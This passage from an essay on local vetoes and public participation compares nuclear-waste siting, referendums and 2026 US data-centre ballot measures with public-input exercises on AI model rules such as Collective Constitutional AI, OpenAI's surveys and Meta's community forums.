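SKB then turned mainly to places that already had nuclear plants. Some refused, but Östhammar and Oskarshamn agreed to test drilling, and in 2009 SKB chose Östhammar, which has three reactors at Forsmark. The municipal council consented in October 2020, 28 years after SKB's letter, and the government approved the project in 2022.

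Since 1987, Finnish law has given the host municipality an absolute veto over nuclear facilities. Eurajoki, which has nuclear reactors, opposed a waste store for years before its council changed course in the 1990s, partly because it wanted the tax revenue. In January 2000 the council voted 20 to 7 in favour of the store.

In 1998 a federal panel judged Canada's plan to bury nuclear waste technically sound but without broad public support. The country's Nuclear Waste Management Organization started again in 2010 by inviting communities to come forward, and 22 did. They could withdraw at any point before signing a final agreement. In 2024, 77 percent of voters in Ignace, a town of about 1,200 people in north-western Ontario, were in favour, and the town council agreed. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation voted that November to move to the next stage, and the organisation chose the site later the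 same month. The First Nation stressed that it had agreed to detailed studies but had not yet approved the store.

A right to refuse can make people more willing to let a project begin. Residents who can still say no ten years later can let geologists in and see what they find, whereas those without a veto have to fight the first drilling rig because each later stage will be harder to stop. A veto also means the developer has to keep the community's goodwill the whole time.

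But these three countries don't prove that the veto produced the consent. Östhammar and Eurajoki had lived with reactors for decades, many of their residents worked at them, and Eurajoki was already storing spent fuel in pools. Ignace consented without having a reactor, but it volunteered, so it was probably friendlier to the idea than most towns. *In Whose Backyard?* (Di Nucci and Brunnengräber, 2017) assumes that the countries furthest ahead have preferred voluntary siting, and examines how far compensation and trust together could ease the search for a site. Finland and Sweden have unusually high trust in public authorities, with or without a veto.

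Voluntary siting has also failed. In 2013 two borough councils in Cumbria, the English county where Wynne's sheep farmers lived, voted to continue the search for a local waste site. The government had promised that the county council would also have to agree. The county council voted against, and the search in west Cumbria stopped.

### Yucca Mountain

In the United States, by contrast, Congress could override a state's objection to hosting a nuclear waste repository. A 1982 law set up a search for a site in several states, but in 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no commercial reactors. Nevada's governor objected in 2002, and Congress overrode him within months.

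After being overridden in 2002, Nevada fought the project in the courts and in Congress, where one of its senators, Harry Reid, became majority leader. The Obama administration moved to withdraw the application in 2010, after the government had spent about $15 billion. Overriding Nevada did not save time. The spent fuel is still at dozens of plants around the country, and taxpayers compensate the utilities for storing it.

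Paying Nevadans would probably not have helped either. Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990) surveyed 1,001 people in the state and 1,201 across the country for *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*. An offer of yearly payments did not significantly reduce Nevadans' opposition to a local repository. Their willingness to accept one depended especially on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was and how much they trusted the Department of Energy to run the site safely. Kunreuther and colleagues suggested strict federal standards and local control over the repository's operation.

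### When money makes it worse

An offer of money seems to have turned Swiss residents against a waste storage site. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 people in an area of central Switzerland that was a candidate for the site. At first, 50.8 percent said they would accept it in their community. The interviewers then asked again, adding that parliament would pay every resident compensation each year, and acceptance fell to 24.6 percent. In a second survey, of 206 people, it fell from 41.0 to 27.4 percent, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013). The first survey offered thousands of dollars per person per year, and raising the offer persuaded almost nobody who had refused a smaller one.

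Frey and Oberholzer-Gee's explanation is that money crowds out civic duty. Someone who is asked to take the country's waste because it has to go somewhere may agree out of a sense of obligation. When money is offered, the same request looks like a sale, and most people don't want to sell their safety. The economist Bolle groups the finding with a study of Israeli kindergartens that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. The parents came even later, perhaps because they felt they were paying for the extra time.

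The survey has weaknesses as a guide to policy. The same people answered both questions within minutes, so some may have reacted to the sudden change in terms. Saying no to an interviewer also has no consequences. Residents of Wolfenschiessen, the village next to the proposed site, later voted yes in a real vote, although compensation was being offered by then.

Communities that have the power to refuse can also be paid. Ignace's agreement is worth about C$170 million over several decades, and the two Swedish finalists negotiated a development package with the nuclear industry. These communities were already free to say no when they bargained over the money. *Fair siting procedures* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1996) found that residents' willingness to host an unwelcome facility depended largely on its expected risks and economic effects. Whether residents accepted the siting rules also helped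 predict their willingness, and they accepted the rules they thought were fair.

For the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), researchers at the University of Virginia asked Americans who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate for every resident would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, though 22 percent would accept only payments above $1 million. Among people with household incomes over $150,000, the median was $50,000. These results do not contradict the Swiss survey, because half of the Swiss respondents had been ready to accept the waste for nothing and so had a sense of duty that money could displace. The Americans had already declined to support a data centre, and asking people to name a price encourages them to give one.

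### Zwentendorf and the Swiss crop moratorium

Austria had finished its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, when it asked voters in November 1978 whether to switch it on. They said no by 50.5 to 49.5 percent, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month, and the reactor has never run.

The result was partly about Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who had hinted that he would resign if he lost. Some of his opponents presumably voted against the reactor to get rid of him. He stayed, and won the next year's election with a larger majority. Opposition was strongest in Vorarlberg, where about 84 percent voted no. Vorarlberg is at the far end of the country from Zwentendorf, so the vote does not look like simple nimbyism.

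The referendum also did not leave the country bitterly divided for long, despite a margin of one percentage point. Austrians came to regard their opposition to nuclear power as a point of national agreement, and parliament wrote it into constitutional law in 1999. The vote was a serious defeat for the government, which had wanted the reactor, but it settled the dispute rather well.

In November 2005, 55.7 percent of Swiss voters and a majority in every canton backed a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops, despite the government's opposition. Parliament has repeatedly extended the moratorium, even after a national research programme reported in 2012 that it had found no particular danger to health or the environment from such plants. A pause that voters approve as temporary can therefore last well beyond its original term.

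Swiss voters accepted some uses of genetic modification. In 1998, two thirds of them had rejected a much broader initiative that would have banned genetically modified animals and restricted medical research. They apparently distinguished between research that might cure diseases and crops that few Swiss shoppers wanted, and they gave up little by refusing the crops. Many farmers also liked the moratorium on growing them, because it let them market all Swiss produce as free of genetic modification.

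### Data centres on the ballot

The largest set of such votes took place in the United States in 2026, on local measures about data centres. A data centre for AI is a warehouse of computers that can use as much electricity as a city. Voters chose to limit development in 46 of the 47 measures decided by 13 November, according to McCauley (2026), *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*. They decided 41 of the measures on 3 November, the day of the midterm elections. The table sorts these using the list in Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development*.

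| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centres | 5 | Passed |
| Ban some, such as large ones | 12 | Passed |
| Pause development for six months | 3 | Passed |
| Bring unzoned land under zoning rules | 2 | Passed |
| Require a public vote on certain large projects | 2 | Passed |
| Require financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Passed |
| Advisory vote against data centres | 2 | Passed |
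| Rezone land or permit data centres on it | 5 | Failed |
| Uphold outline terms with a developer | 1 | Failed |
| Advisory vote for data centres | 7 | Failed |
| Require reviews and hearings for certain developments | 1 | Failed |

Only the last result favoured developers. The list is less uniform than "46 of 47" suggests, because nine of the measures were advisory and some others only added a step to the process. In Grove City, Ohio, for instance, developers must now win a public vote for any project that covers more than 50 acres or uses more than 20 megawatts. The measures also weren't independent of one another, since four of the five rezoning votes were in Wilmington, Ohio.

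*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that citizens' petitions had started more than half of the measures and 77 percent of all the votes went against data centres. About half of the measures were in Ohio. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) describes how a campaign called Conserve Ohio helped local leaders in many places there draft the wording. The three towns in Maine that voted for a pause did so after the governor had vetoed a statewide moratorium. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, sees the veto as a reason why communities turned to the ballot.

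Campaigners mostly talked about electricity bills, pollution, water, noise and the loss of farmland. An organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up at almost every door. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds local control to the list. These reports rely heavily on activists, but Gallup has also asked opponents across the country for their reasons. In its survey, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, half of opponents mentioned the use of resources, with 18 percent naming water and 18 percent energy. About a fifth mentioned the quality of local life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher bills. Bills may matter less than the campaigns suggest. *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (Axios, 2026) describes a November 2025 poll in which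 worries about a community's quality of life were twice as important as electricity prices in explaining how much people supported a data centre.

Some voters may have been judging the AI industry as well as the building. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) summarises a randomised survey experiment that compared data centres with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. People seemed to weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities, but to treat a data centre as a question about the industry as a whole. That is understandable, since few of them will ever get to vote on anything else the industry does.

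### Why the towns that voted are not typical

The count of 47 includes only places where a developer was interested in building and, usually, where somebody was angry enough to collect signatures. A town that was happy with its data centre would not have held a vote. This is the opposite of the fault in the studies of wind and solar farms that left out projects opponents had defeated.

As of April, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed several other petitions that never led to a vote. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed. A judge in Independence, also in Missouri, ruled that residents could not force a vote on a tax incentive. In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed the ordinance that petitioners had challenged, so no vote was needed. These missing votes would not all have gone the same way. Joplin's petition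 might have failed because few people cared, while opponents in Independence might have won easily.

National polls suggest that a fairer sample of towns would also have leaned against data centres, though not by 46 to 1. Gallup found in March 2026 that 71 percent of Americans opposed one in their area, compared with 53 percent for a nuclear plant. The exact level is doubtful. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports 61 percent, up from about 49 percent in February and March, when Gallup found 71 percent. The two questions must have differed in some important way. These opinions are also new and could change again, since the poll that Axios described had found more supporters than opponents, 40 to 32 percent, only a few months earlier.

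Harwood, North Dakota, which has about 940 people, was the only town to side with the developer in November. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, reports that 325 of 430 voters rejected a proposal to require independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects. A data centre was already being built there. The resident behind the proposal said that people had learned of the data centre only about three weeks before construction began, and the mayor had signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer that summer. The company says it held many town halls and other meetings, more than the law required. According to the theory of procedural fairness, the late notice should have made residents angry. Perhaps most of them wanted the jobs and tax revenue, or saw little point in new rules once the data centre was being built.

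On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, also sided with a developer. They allowed the town to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre under construction, according to *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026). McCauley had pointed out beforehand that the vote was on the financing and that the data centre might be built either way. Later in December, Hollis, Maine, votes on a pause, and Mandan, North Dakota, votes on a ban.

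In both towns that backed a data centre, builders had started work before the vote. Two towns are too few to establish a rule, and Austrians rejected a reactor that was already finished. But developers may well notice the pattern and decide to build first and hold the vote afterwards.

### Who gets to vote

In November 2016, the Florida Keys held two votes on the same day on whether to allow a trial of genetically modified mosquitoes, with opposite results. The British company Oxitec wanted to release males whose offspring would die young, to reduce the population of a species that spreads dengue and Zika. It planned to hold the trial in Key Haven, a suburb of Key West. About 58 percent of voters across the county supported the trial, but about 65 percent of voters in Key Haven opposed it.

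Both results were advisory, but the elected mosquito control board took them seriously and allowed a trial, though not in Key Haven. In 2021 Oxitec released a newer kind of mosquito in other parts of the Keys, where no neighbourhood had held its own vote. People who think the county should decide can say that the majority got its trial, while those who think the neighbours should decide can say that the board solved its problem by moving the trial to people it had not asked.

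This is the boundary problem in practice, and sometimes it is the larger group that refuses. Wolfenschiessen voted for the Swiss waste store, but its canton, Nidwalden, blocked it in 1995 and again in 2002. In Nevada, the government of Nye County, where Yucca Mountain lies, has supported the repository that the state has fought for decades. The two Cumbrian boroughs wanted to continue, but their county did not. A village that hosts a waste store gets most of the jobs and compensation, while the rest of the region gets lorry traffic and fears damage to its reputation. With the mosquitoes, the benefits would have spread across the islands, while the neighbours would have borne any risk.

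Whoever draws the boundary of the voting area can therefore decide the result, often without persuading any voters. After Nidwalden's second refusal, the Swiss government removed the cantonal veto from the law, according to Swissinfo's *Will nuclear waste ever be as welcome in Switzerland*. The waste agency later chose a site in the north of the country, and the vote, expected in about ten years, should be nationwide. A member of the region's observer group for the project told Swissinfo he was sure that most Swiss would be happy for the waste to be stored somewhere other than their own backyard. He is probably right, which would make a national vote much easier to win than a cantonal one.

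### One yes or hundreds

Whether a veto blocks a technology depends a good deal on how many communities have to agree. When every resident has to consent, even a popular project is almost certain to fail, as Hansson showed. A search for a single waste store has the opposite arithmetic, because it needs only one willing community. Suppose 20 places have suitable rock and each has a 10 percent chance of accepting, independently of the others:

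P(at least one accepts) = 1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

A developer that needs one site and can ask 20 communities will probably find one, even if nine in ten would refuse. Storuman and Malå could both say no without ending Sweden's search for a nuclear waste site. But a company that needs ten sites for data centres can expect only two from the same 20 communities. Austria's reactor depended on a single national referendum in 1978, so one refusal was enough to stop it.

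The calculation is too optimistic if communities influence one another, as they do when the same campaign drafts their ballot measures or the same accident frightens them. It also leaves out how long the process takes, which in Sweden was nearly three decades. Still, it explains more of the contrast between nuclear waste and data centres than the quality of the consultation does. The choices also differ, because a town that refuses a data centre can go without one, while nuclear waste already exists and refusing to store it in one place means leaving it in another.

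### Does a refusal mean that participation worked?

Defenders of a local veto say that people are not really being asked for their consent if only one answer will count, and that a process that always ended in approval would look like manipulation, the bottom rung of Arnstein's ladder of participation. Refusals also provide information. SKB learned in Storuman and Malå that it should look elsewhere, and an industry used to tax breaks and confidentiality agreements learned from the American votes what its neighbours thought of these arrangements.

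Critics reply that local voters give full weight to the harms they would bear but little to the benefits for people elsewhere. A data centre in Grove City might help a hospital a thousand miles away read scans faster, but the hospital's staff and patients have no vote in Grove City. The National Security Institute argues that American security will depend on data centres and says that public opposition has stalled or blocked more than $100 billion worth of projects. TechRadar reports that President Trump has accused towns that refuse data centres of choosing poverty. Refusals can also shift harm to people who had no vote. Austria, for example, later built a coal plant at Dürnrohr, close to its unused reactor.

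Coal smoke is the critics' strongest example, because coal power has killed far more people than nuclear power per unit of electricity. Their argument about data centres is weaker. Clark and Halsey (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, judge that ageing power grids and delays in connecting to them threaten the building boom far more than local opposition does. If so, a town's refusal may do the country little harm, because another project in the queue can use the electricity. A developer who claims that a project will benefit the nation enormously should also be able to share enough of those benefits with one town to win its vote.

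Critics can answer that this invites extortion, and that offering money can reduce support, as it did in the Swiss survey. They can add that polls about data centres "in your area" don't measure opposition to data centres in general. If 71 percent of people want them built somewhere else and every town has a veto, the country will end up with none, even though each town voted sensibly and most people may want some. A national vote would avoid this, but it would let the majority put the burden on whichever place has the fewest voters, which is roughly what Congress did to Nevada.

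Some laws try to limit the local veto instead of giving the final say to either the town or the nation. Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts initiative would require local voter approval and other conditions* describes a proposal that would make each data centre win the approval of two thirds of the local electorate. It would also require proof of a sufficient water supply and a contract that shields other customers from the data centre's electricity costs. These two requirements address some of the most common complaints, and a state could impose them without the vote. The two-thirds rule, however, would strengthen the veto by letting a minority of just over a third block a project that most residents wanted.

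Swedish law has a better compromise. A municipality can refuse a nuclear waste store, but the government may override it if the store is vital to the nation and no other site is more suitable. The government therefore has to look for a willing municipality before it can override a refusal, and it never had to use this power in Östhammar. A data centre developer would find the same test very hard to pass, because a data centre can go almost anywhere with enough electricity.

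## What has citizen participation in decisions about AI changed so far?

A town that votes on a data centre can keep it out, but it has no say over how AI models behave. The companies that make the models write the rules for their behaviour. Since 2022, a few companies and governments have asked members of the public for advice on these rules, and the advice has changed some details, such as a training principle, a few default settings and some wording in a rulebook. In every exercise run by a company, the company could still overrule the public.

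### A constitution by vote

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about a thousand Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Anthropic was already training Claude with a method called Constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles, the "constitution". During training, an AI model compares pairs of responses and picks the one that fits a principle better, and the chatbot learns to give the kind of response that gets picked. Anthropic's staff had chosen Claude's principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when the public supplied the principles instead.

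A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the population in age, sex, income and region, though not in race, which it could not track. The organisers screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, but did not discuss the statements with one another. Staff cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that training could not meet, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

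Simply taking the most popular statements would have let a majority outvote everyone else. The organisers therefore used software to sort participants by how they voted, which produced two groups, and multiplied the estimated levels of agreement:

Score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

A statement scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 if 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agree with it. If everyone in the larger group agrees but only half of the smaller one does, it scores 0.50, even though more than 80 percent of all participants agree. Both statements would have fallen short of the 0.723 cut-off. Either group could block a statement, so the formula is much stricter than majority rule, although the legal paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The formula protects only minorities that the software detects,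 so people with a rare disability, who would probably be scattered across both groups, could lose every vote.

The organisers took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95, to match the number of separate ideas in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

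The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. Both did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people who chatted with them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the model with the public constitution declined to answer more political questions.

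The researchers could not directly test whether a model follows its constitution, so it is unclear to what extent the public got what it asked for. Participants also had no chance to say which principle should take priority when two conflict.

The public's model was only for research, but *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic used one of the public's clauses to train Claude 3, which it did release. Anthropic added the clause, a principle about respecting disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution in 2024. Anthropic's own staff wrote the much longer constitution that the company published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts.

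### OpenAI's grants and its survey

In 2023 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave $100,000 each to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop methods for gathering public input on AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that one team produced guidelines for AI assistants that more than 72 percent of Democrats, of Republicans and of independents supported, even on vaccine information. Other teams found that opinions often changed from one day to the next, and that people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI. Both findings make it harder to write the public's values into a model permanently. The grants did not oblige OpenAI to adopt anything. In January 2024 it announced a new team, Collective Alignment, to build a system for using public input.

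OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries on the Model Spec, the public document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Participants had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. OpenAI did not ask participants to read the Model Spec, but it then had an AI model rank the same responses according to it. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

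The 80 percent figure does not mean that the public approved four fifths of the rules. OpenAI had trained the ranking model on human preference data, so it might agree with people for reasons that have little to do with the text of the Model Spec. OpenAI also chose the prompts. Someone who ranks four responses to one political question has not considered what happens when millions of people receive the same response.

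Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, some of which OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted, some they postponed and some they rejected. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI clarified its guidance on political content but did not accept participants' preference for allowing tailored political content. OpenAI gives mass manipulation as an example of a risk that its data could not reveal. That risk is a sensible reason to overrule a survey, but participants had no chance to respond to it, and OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with them.

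The company has continued the research. In January 2026 it released a dataset that pairs disputed prompts with the standards people used to judge the responses. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset, which outsiders can use to study why a crowd preferred one response to another.

### Meta's forums and the industry forum

Meta has run its Community Forums since 2022. The company chooses a topic, and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab helps it recruit a representative sample and runs a deliberative poll online. Participants talk in groups of eight to ten with an AI moderator. Meta's staff decide what to do with the survey answers.

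| Forum | Participants | Changes that Meta attributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| Bullying in the metaverse, 2022 | More than 6,300 in 32 countries | "Mute assist", a tool that detects speech in virtual worlds |
| Generative AI, 2023 | 1,545 in 4 countries | User notifications, policy on chatbot memory, a more neutral default style |
| Generative AI, 2024 | 887 in 5 countries | None named |
| AI agents, 2025 (with other companies) | 503 in 2 countries | None named |

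Even the changes in the table are hard to verify, because Meta is the only source for them and outsiders can't tell what it would have done anyway. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports an overwhelming consensus that chatbots should draw on people's past conversations if users know about it. This result suits a company that wants to sell personalised products. In 2024 one guiding question was how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", which assumes that they should. As in the surveys that Arnstein criticised, Meta's questions limited what people could ask for.

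Meta has also been slow to report back. When the results of the 2024 forum came out, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* promised that Meta would publish more about how it used them and that Stanford would hold calls to update past participants. But Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, lists what participants said but no changes that followed. Meta says that public input may influence its decisions over a long period, which could be true but is hard to check.

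In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab convened a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Meta, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, academics and civil society groups checked the briefing materials for balance, and the 503 participants came from nationally representative samples in the United States and India. Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks and wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if the agent had to ask for approval before finalising anything. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing.

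A shared forum makes it harder for one company to fit the questions to its own products, but it also leaves no company clearly responsible for responding. In their accounts of the forum, neither Stanford nor Meta identifies a change that resulted from it. Cohere's chief AI officer said that the participants' views "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". Stanford planned a second forum for 2026, with more companies.

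Meta held another forum with Stanford that November, on wearable devices such as AI glasses. The report (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026) includes a question about who should decide where people may use the glasses, a subject that the earlier forums mostly avoided.

### Panels in Britain, Belgium and Taiwan

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, attended mainly by ministers, company executives and researchers. At the same time, Connected by Data, a non-profit, convened a People's Panel on AI. Its 11 members, chosen by lottery, attended public events around the summit and then wrote recommendations. They asked for a global AI body that included citizens, a continuing national conversation about AI, and training for people whose work would change. The panel had no formal role at the summit, and the government had not promised to respond.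 Eleven people are also too few to represent a country, though they could show that ordinary people can follow the subject.

Belgium gave its panel a more official position. While it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union in 2024, it invited 60 residents chosen by lot to spend three weekends discussing what Europe should do about AI. They welcomed many uses of the technology but wanted people to remain in control of it. However, negotiators had agreed the main text of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, two months before the panel first met, so the panel could at most influence how governments applied the law and what they did next.

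Taiwan offers the strongest evidence that citizen participation has changed the law. In March 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, and about 450 of the people who responded joined an online deliberation about AI and false information. They favoured stricter duties for large platforms. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires online advertising platforms to verify who their advertisers are and to disclose the use of deepfakes. The deliberation may have made the law easier to pass, but fake celebrity advertisements were already a national scandal, and the government might well have acted without consulting citizens.

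### Public comment in three countries

Most governments that want the public's views on AI still only publish a document and invite comments. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three such consultations. Australia asked about responsible AI in general, Colombia about a draft roadmap for adopting AI ethically, and the United States about models that let anyone download their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

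| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | About nine weeks in 2023 | About five weeks in 2024 | About one week in 2024 |
| Responses | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group of respondents | Individuals (36%) | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) |

None of the governments did much to reach people who don't already follow technology policy. Colombia released its draft two days before the consultation opened and did not attach it to the announcement, so one respondent had trouble finding it. The American notice contained 9 main questions and 52 sub-questions. Australia made the most effort, adding several roundtables and a virtual town hall with 345 participants.

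Aaronson and Moreno also found little sign that officials had listened, and considered none of the three governments responsive. The evidence for this is fairly strong in Colombia, where the ministry published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed and left the draft's structure and content intact, although it told the researchers that it had incorporated relevant contributions. The verdict seems harsh on Australia, which published a report linking people's concerns to specific measures, including a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards.

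The American case shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether an agency has listened. Anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models, and in July 2024 the agency advised against restricting them for the time being. The comments may have persuaded it, or it may have held that view from the start. Its report did not explain what difference the comments made, so the people who wrote them can't know.

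### The United Nations and the Citizens' Track

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. A coalition of civil society groups used the occasion to launch the Citizens' Track, a campaign to connect citizens' deliberations around the world to international talks on AI.

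In its white paper, which Davies summarises in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, the campaign asks the organisers of these talks to create "docking points", places on the agenda where delegates would have to hear and consider what citizens' assemblies had concluded. It asks funders to pay for local assemblies and for the institutions that would link them to global meetings. It also says participation "builds deep public legitimacy", a stronger claim than the survey experiments on citizens' assemblies in Belgium and Ireland support.

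Docking points address a weakness of the British and Belgian panels, which nobody was obliged to answer. So far, though, the Citizens' Track on AI has mostly produced proposals and preparations. In September 2026 it was holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. It is also unclear what the assemblies would connect to. Global Network Initiative's *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* criticizes a "glaring lack of clarity" about the purpose of the UN dialogue. The next dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, and Geneva will host an AI summit the same year.

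### How much power changed hands?

Ovadya and colleagues have proposed a scale for comparing exercises like these, called the Democracy Levels. It describes how far control has passed from whoever now decides alone, such as a company, to a democratic process. The scale is modeled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, where control passes in stages from the driver to the machine.

| Level | What the democratic process does |
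|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing. The company decides alone. |
| L1 | Gives advice, which the company interprets as it likes. |
| L2 | Writes a complete decision, which takes effect unless the company rejects or amends it by a method fixed in advance. |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision, within its remit and as far as it is feasible. |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically under set conditions, such as the release of a new model. |
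| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes are used. |

Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI at L1. The public's votes informed the training of a model, which put the exercise above L0, but Anthropic did not announce beforehand how it would edit the public's principles and on what grounds it could reject them, as L2 requires. They note that the same process could have reached L3 if Anthropic had committed to adopting the result.

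By the same test, OpenAI's 2025 survey is at L1, because internal reviewers decided which proposals to accept and weighed them against anything else they thought relevant. But it was further from L2 than Anthropic's project was. Anthropic's participants wrote principles that needed only light editing, whereas OpenAI's ranked examples, and somebody else had to work out which rules the rankings implied.

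Giving participants more power does not always improve a process. Ovadya and colleagues also judge its quality, including whether participants are representative and informed and whether they deliberate. Meta's forums, which they also place at L1, do better on deliberation than Collective Constitutional AI, whose participants cast about 34 quick votes each. I would hesitate to bind a company to rules made that way. But Meta's participants answer survey questions, and its product teams can interpret the answers in several ways. To move up to L2, a company would need to combine the discussion in Meta's forums with the kind of usable text that Collective Constitutional AI produced.

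The levels also don't measure how important a decision is. A binding vote on a chatbot's tone would matter less than advice on whether to release a dangerous model. The binding town votes on data centres rank higher than anything the AI companies have tried, but they concern buildings. None of the company exercises covered how fast the most capable systems should be developed, which is the subject of a proposed global assembly.

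### Participation-washing

Critics have a name for exercises that make a company look democratic while it keeps all its power. Mona Sloane and her colleagues warned of "participation-washing" in machine learning in 2020, by analogy with the greenwashing of polluters. When OpenAI reported on its grants, a trade publication ran an article headed VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?*

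A good deal of evidence supports the charge. OpenAI introduced its survey by stating that no single institution should define how an ideal AI behaves for everyone, but its own reviewers then made the final decisions. Meta chose questions about how to personalise its products. Arnstein would have called all this tokenism, since the companies could reject the public's view on something important and still publish a favourable result when the public agreed with them.

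Ovadya and colleagues reply that the early efforts, though imperfect, build the knowledge and capacity a company needs before it can safely hand over more power. Several of them worked at Meta or for organisations that develop or run such processes, so they have an interest in this view, but it has some merit. Nobody in 2022 knew how to turn a thousand people's opinions into training data. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published their methods and data, including unfavourable results. If critics had persuaded the companies to drop these exercises, the companies would most likely have written the rules alone.

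This defence gets weaker with time. A prototype from 2023 does not need to bind anyone, but three years later the companies were still running exercises at L1. A company serious about building capacity could choose one narrow subject, publish in advance its grounds for rejecting the public's proposals, and accept all proposals that don't meet them. This would require little of the company, and it would be hard to fake.

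In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tested AI agents that interview a person and then argue for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. In the study, 746 people helped divide an imaginary AI safety budget by joining the discussion themselves, sending an agent, or giving their views to a single AI that decided alone. Most preferred to speak for themselves. Sending an agent closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between using the single AI and joining the discussion themselves, and 82 percent of the gap in fairness. New methods can also bring new ways to manipulate the result.

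AI agents could let far more people take part in far more decisions. But in simulated discussions, an agent had more influence if its owner told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative, and some companies' models had more influence than others. People who know how to instruct an agent, or can afford a better one, would therefore have more say. The experiment also didn't bring people together, since AI personas filled all the other places in the discussion.

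### Do these exercises affect anyone outside the room?

Critics who call these exercises participation-washing assume that the public notices them and trusts the companies more as a result. Defenders often assume the same thing, but call this added trust legitimacy. No organizer of the public or private exercises described here has reported measuring whether they changed trust or support among people who did not take part.

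Meta's 2024 forum had a control group of 1,033 people who answered the surveys before and after the forum without joining any discussion (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2025). Comparing the two groups shows how deliberation changed participants' opinions, but not whether hearing about the forum makes other people trust Meta.

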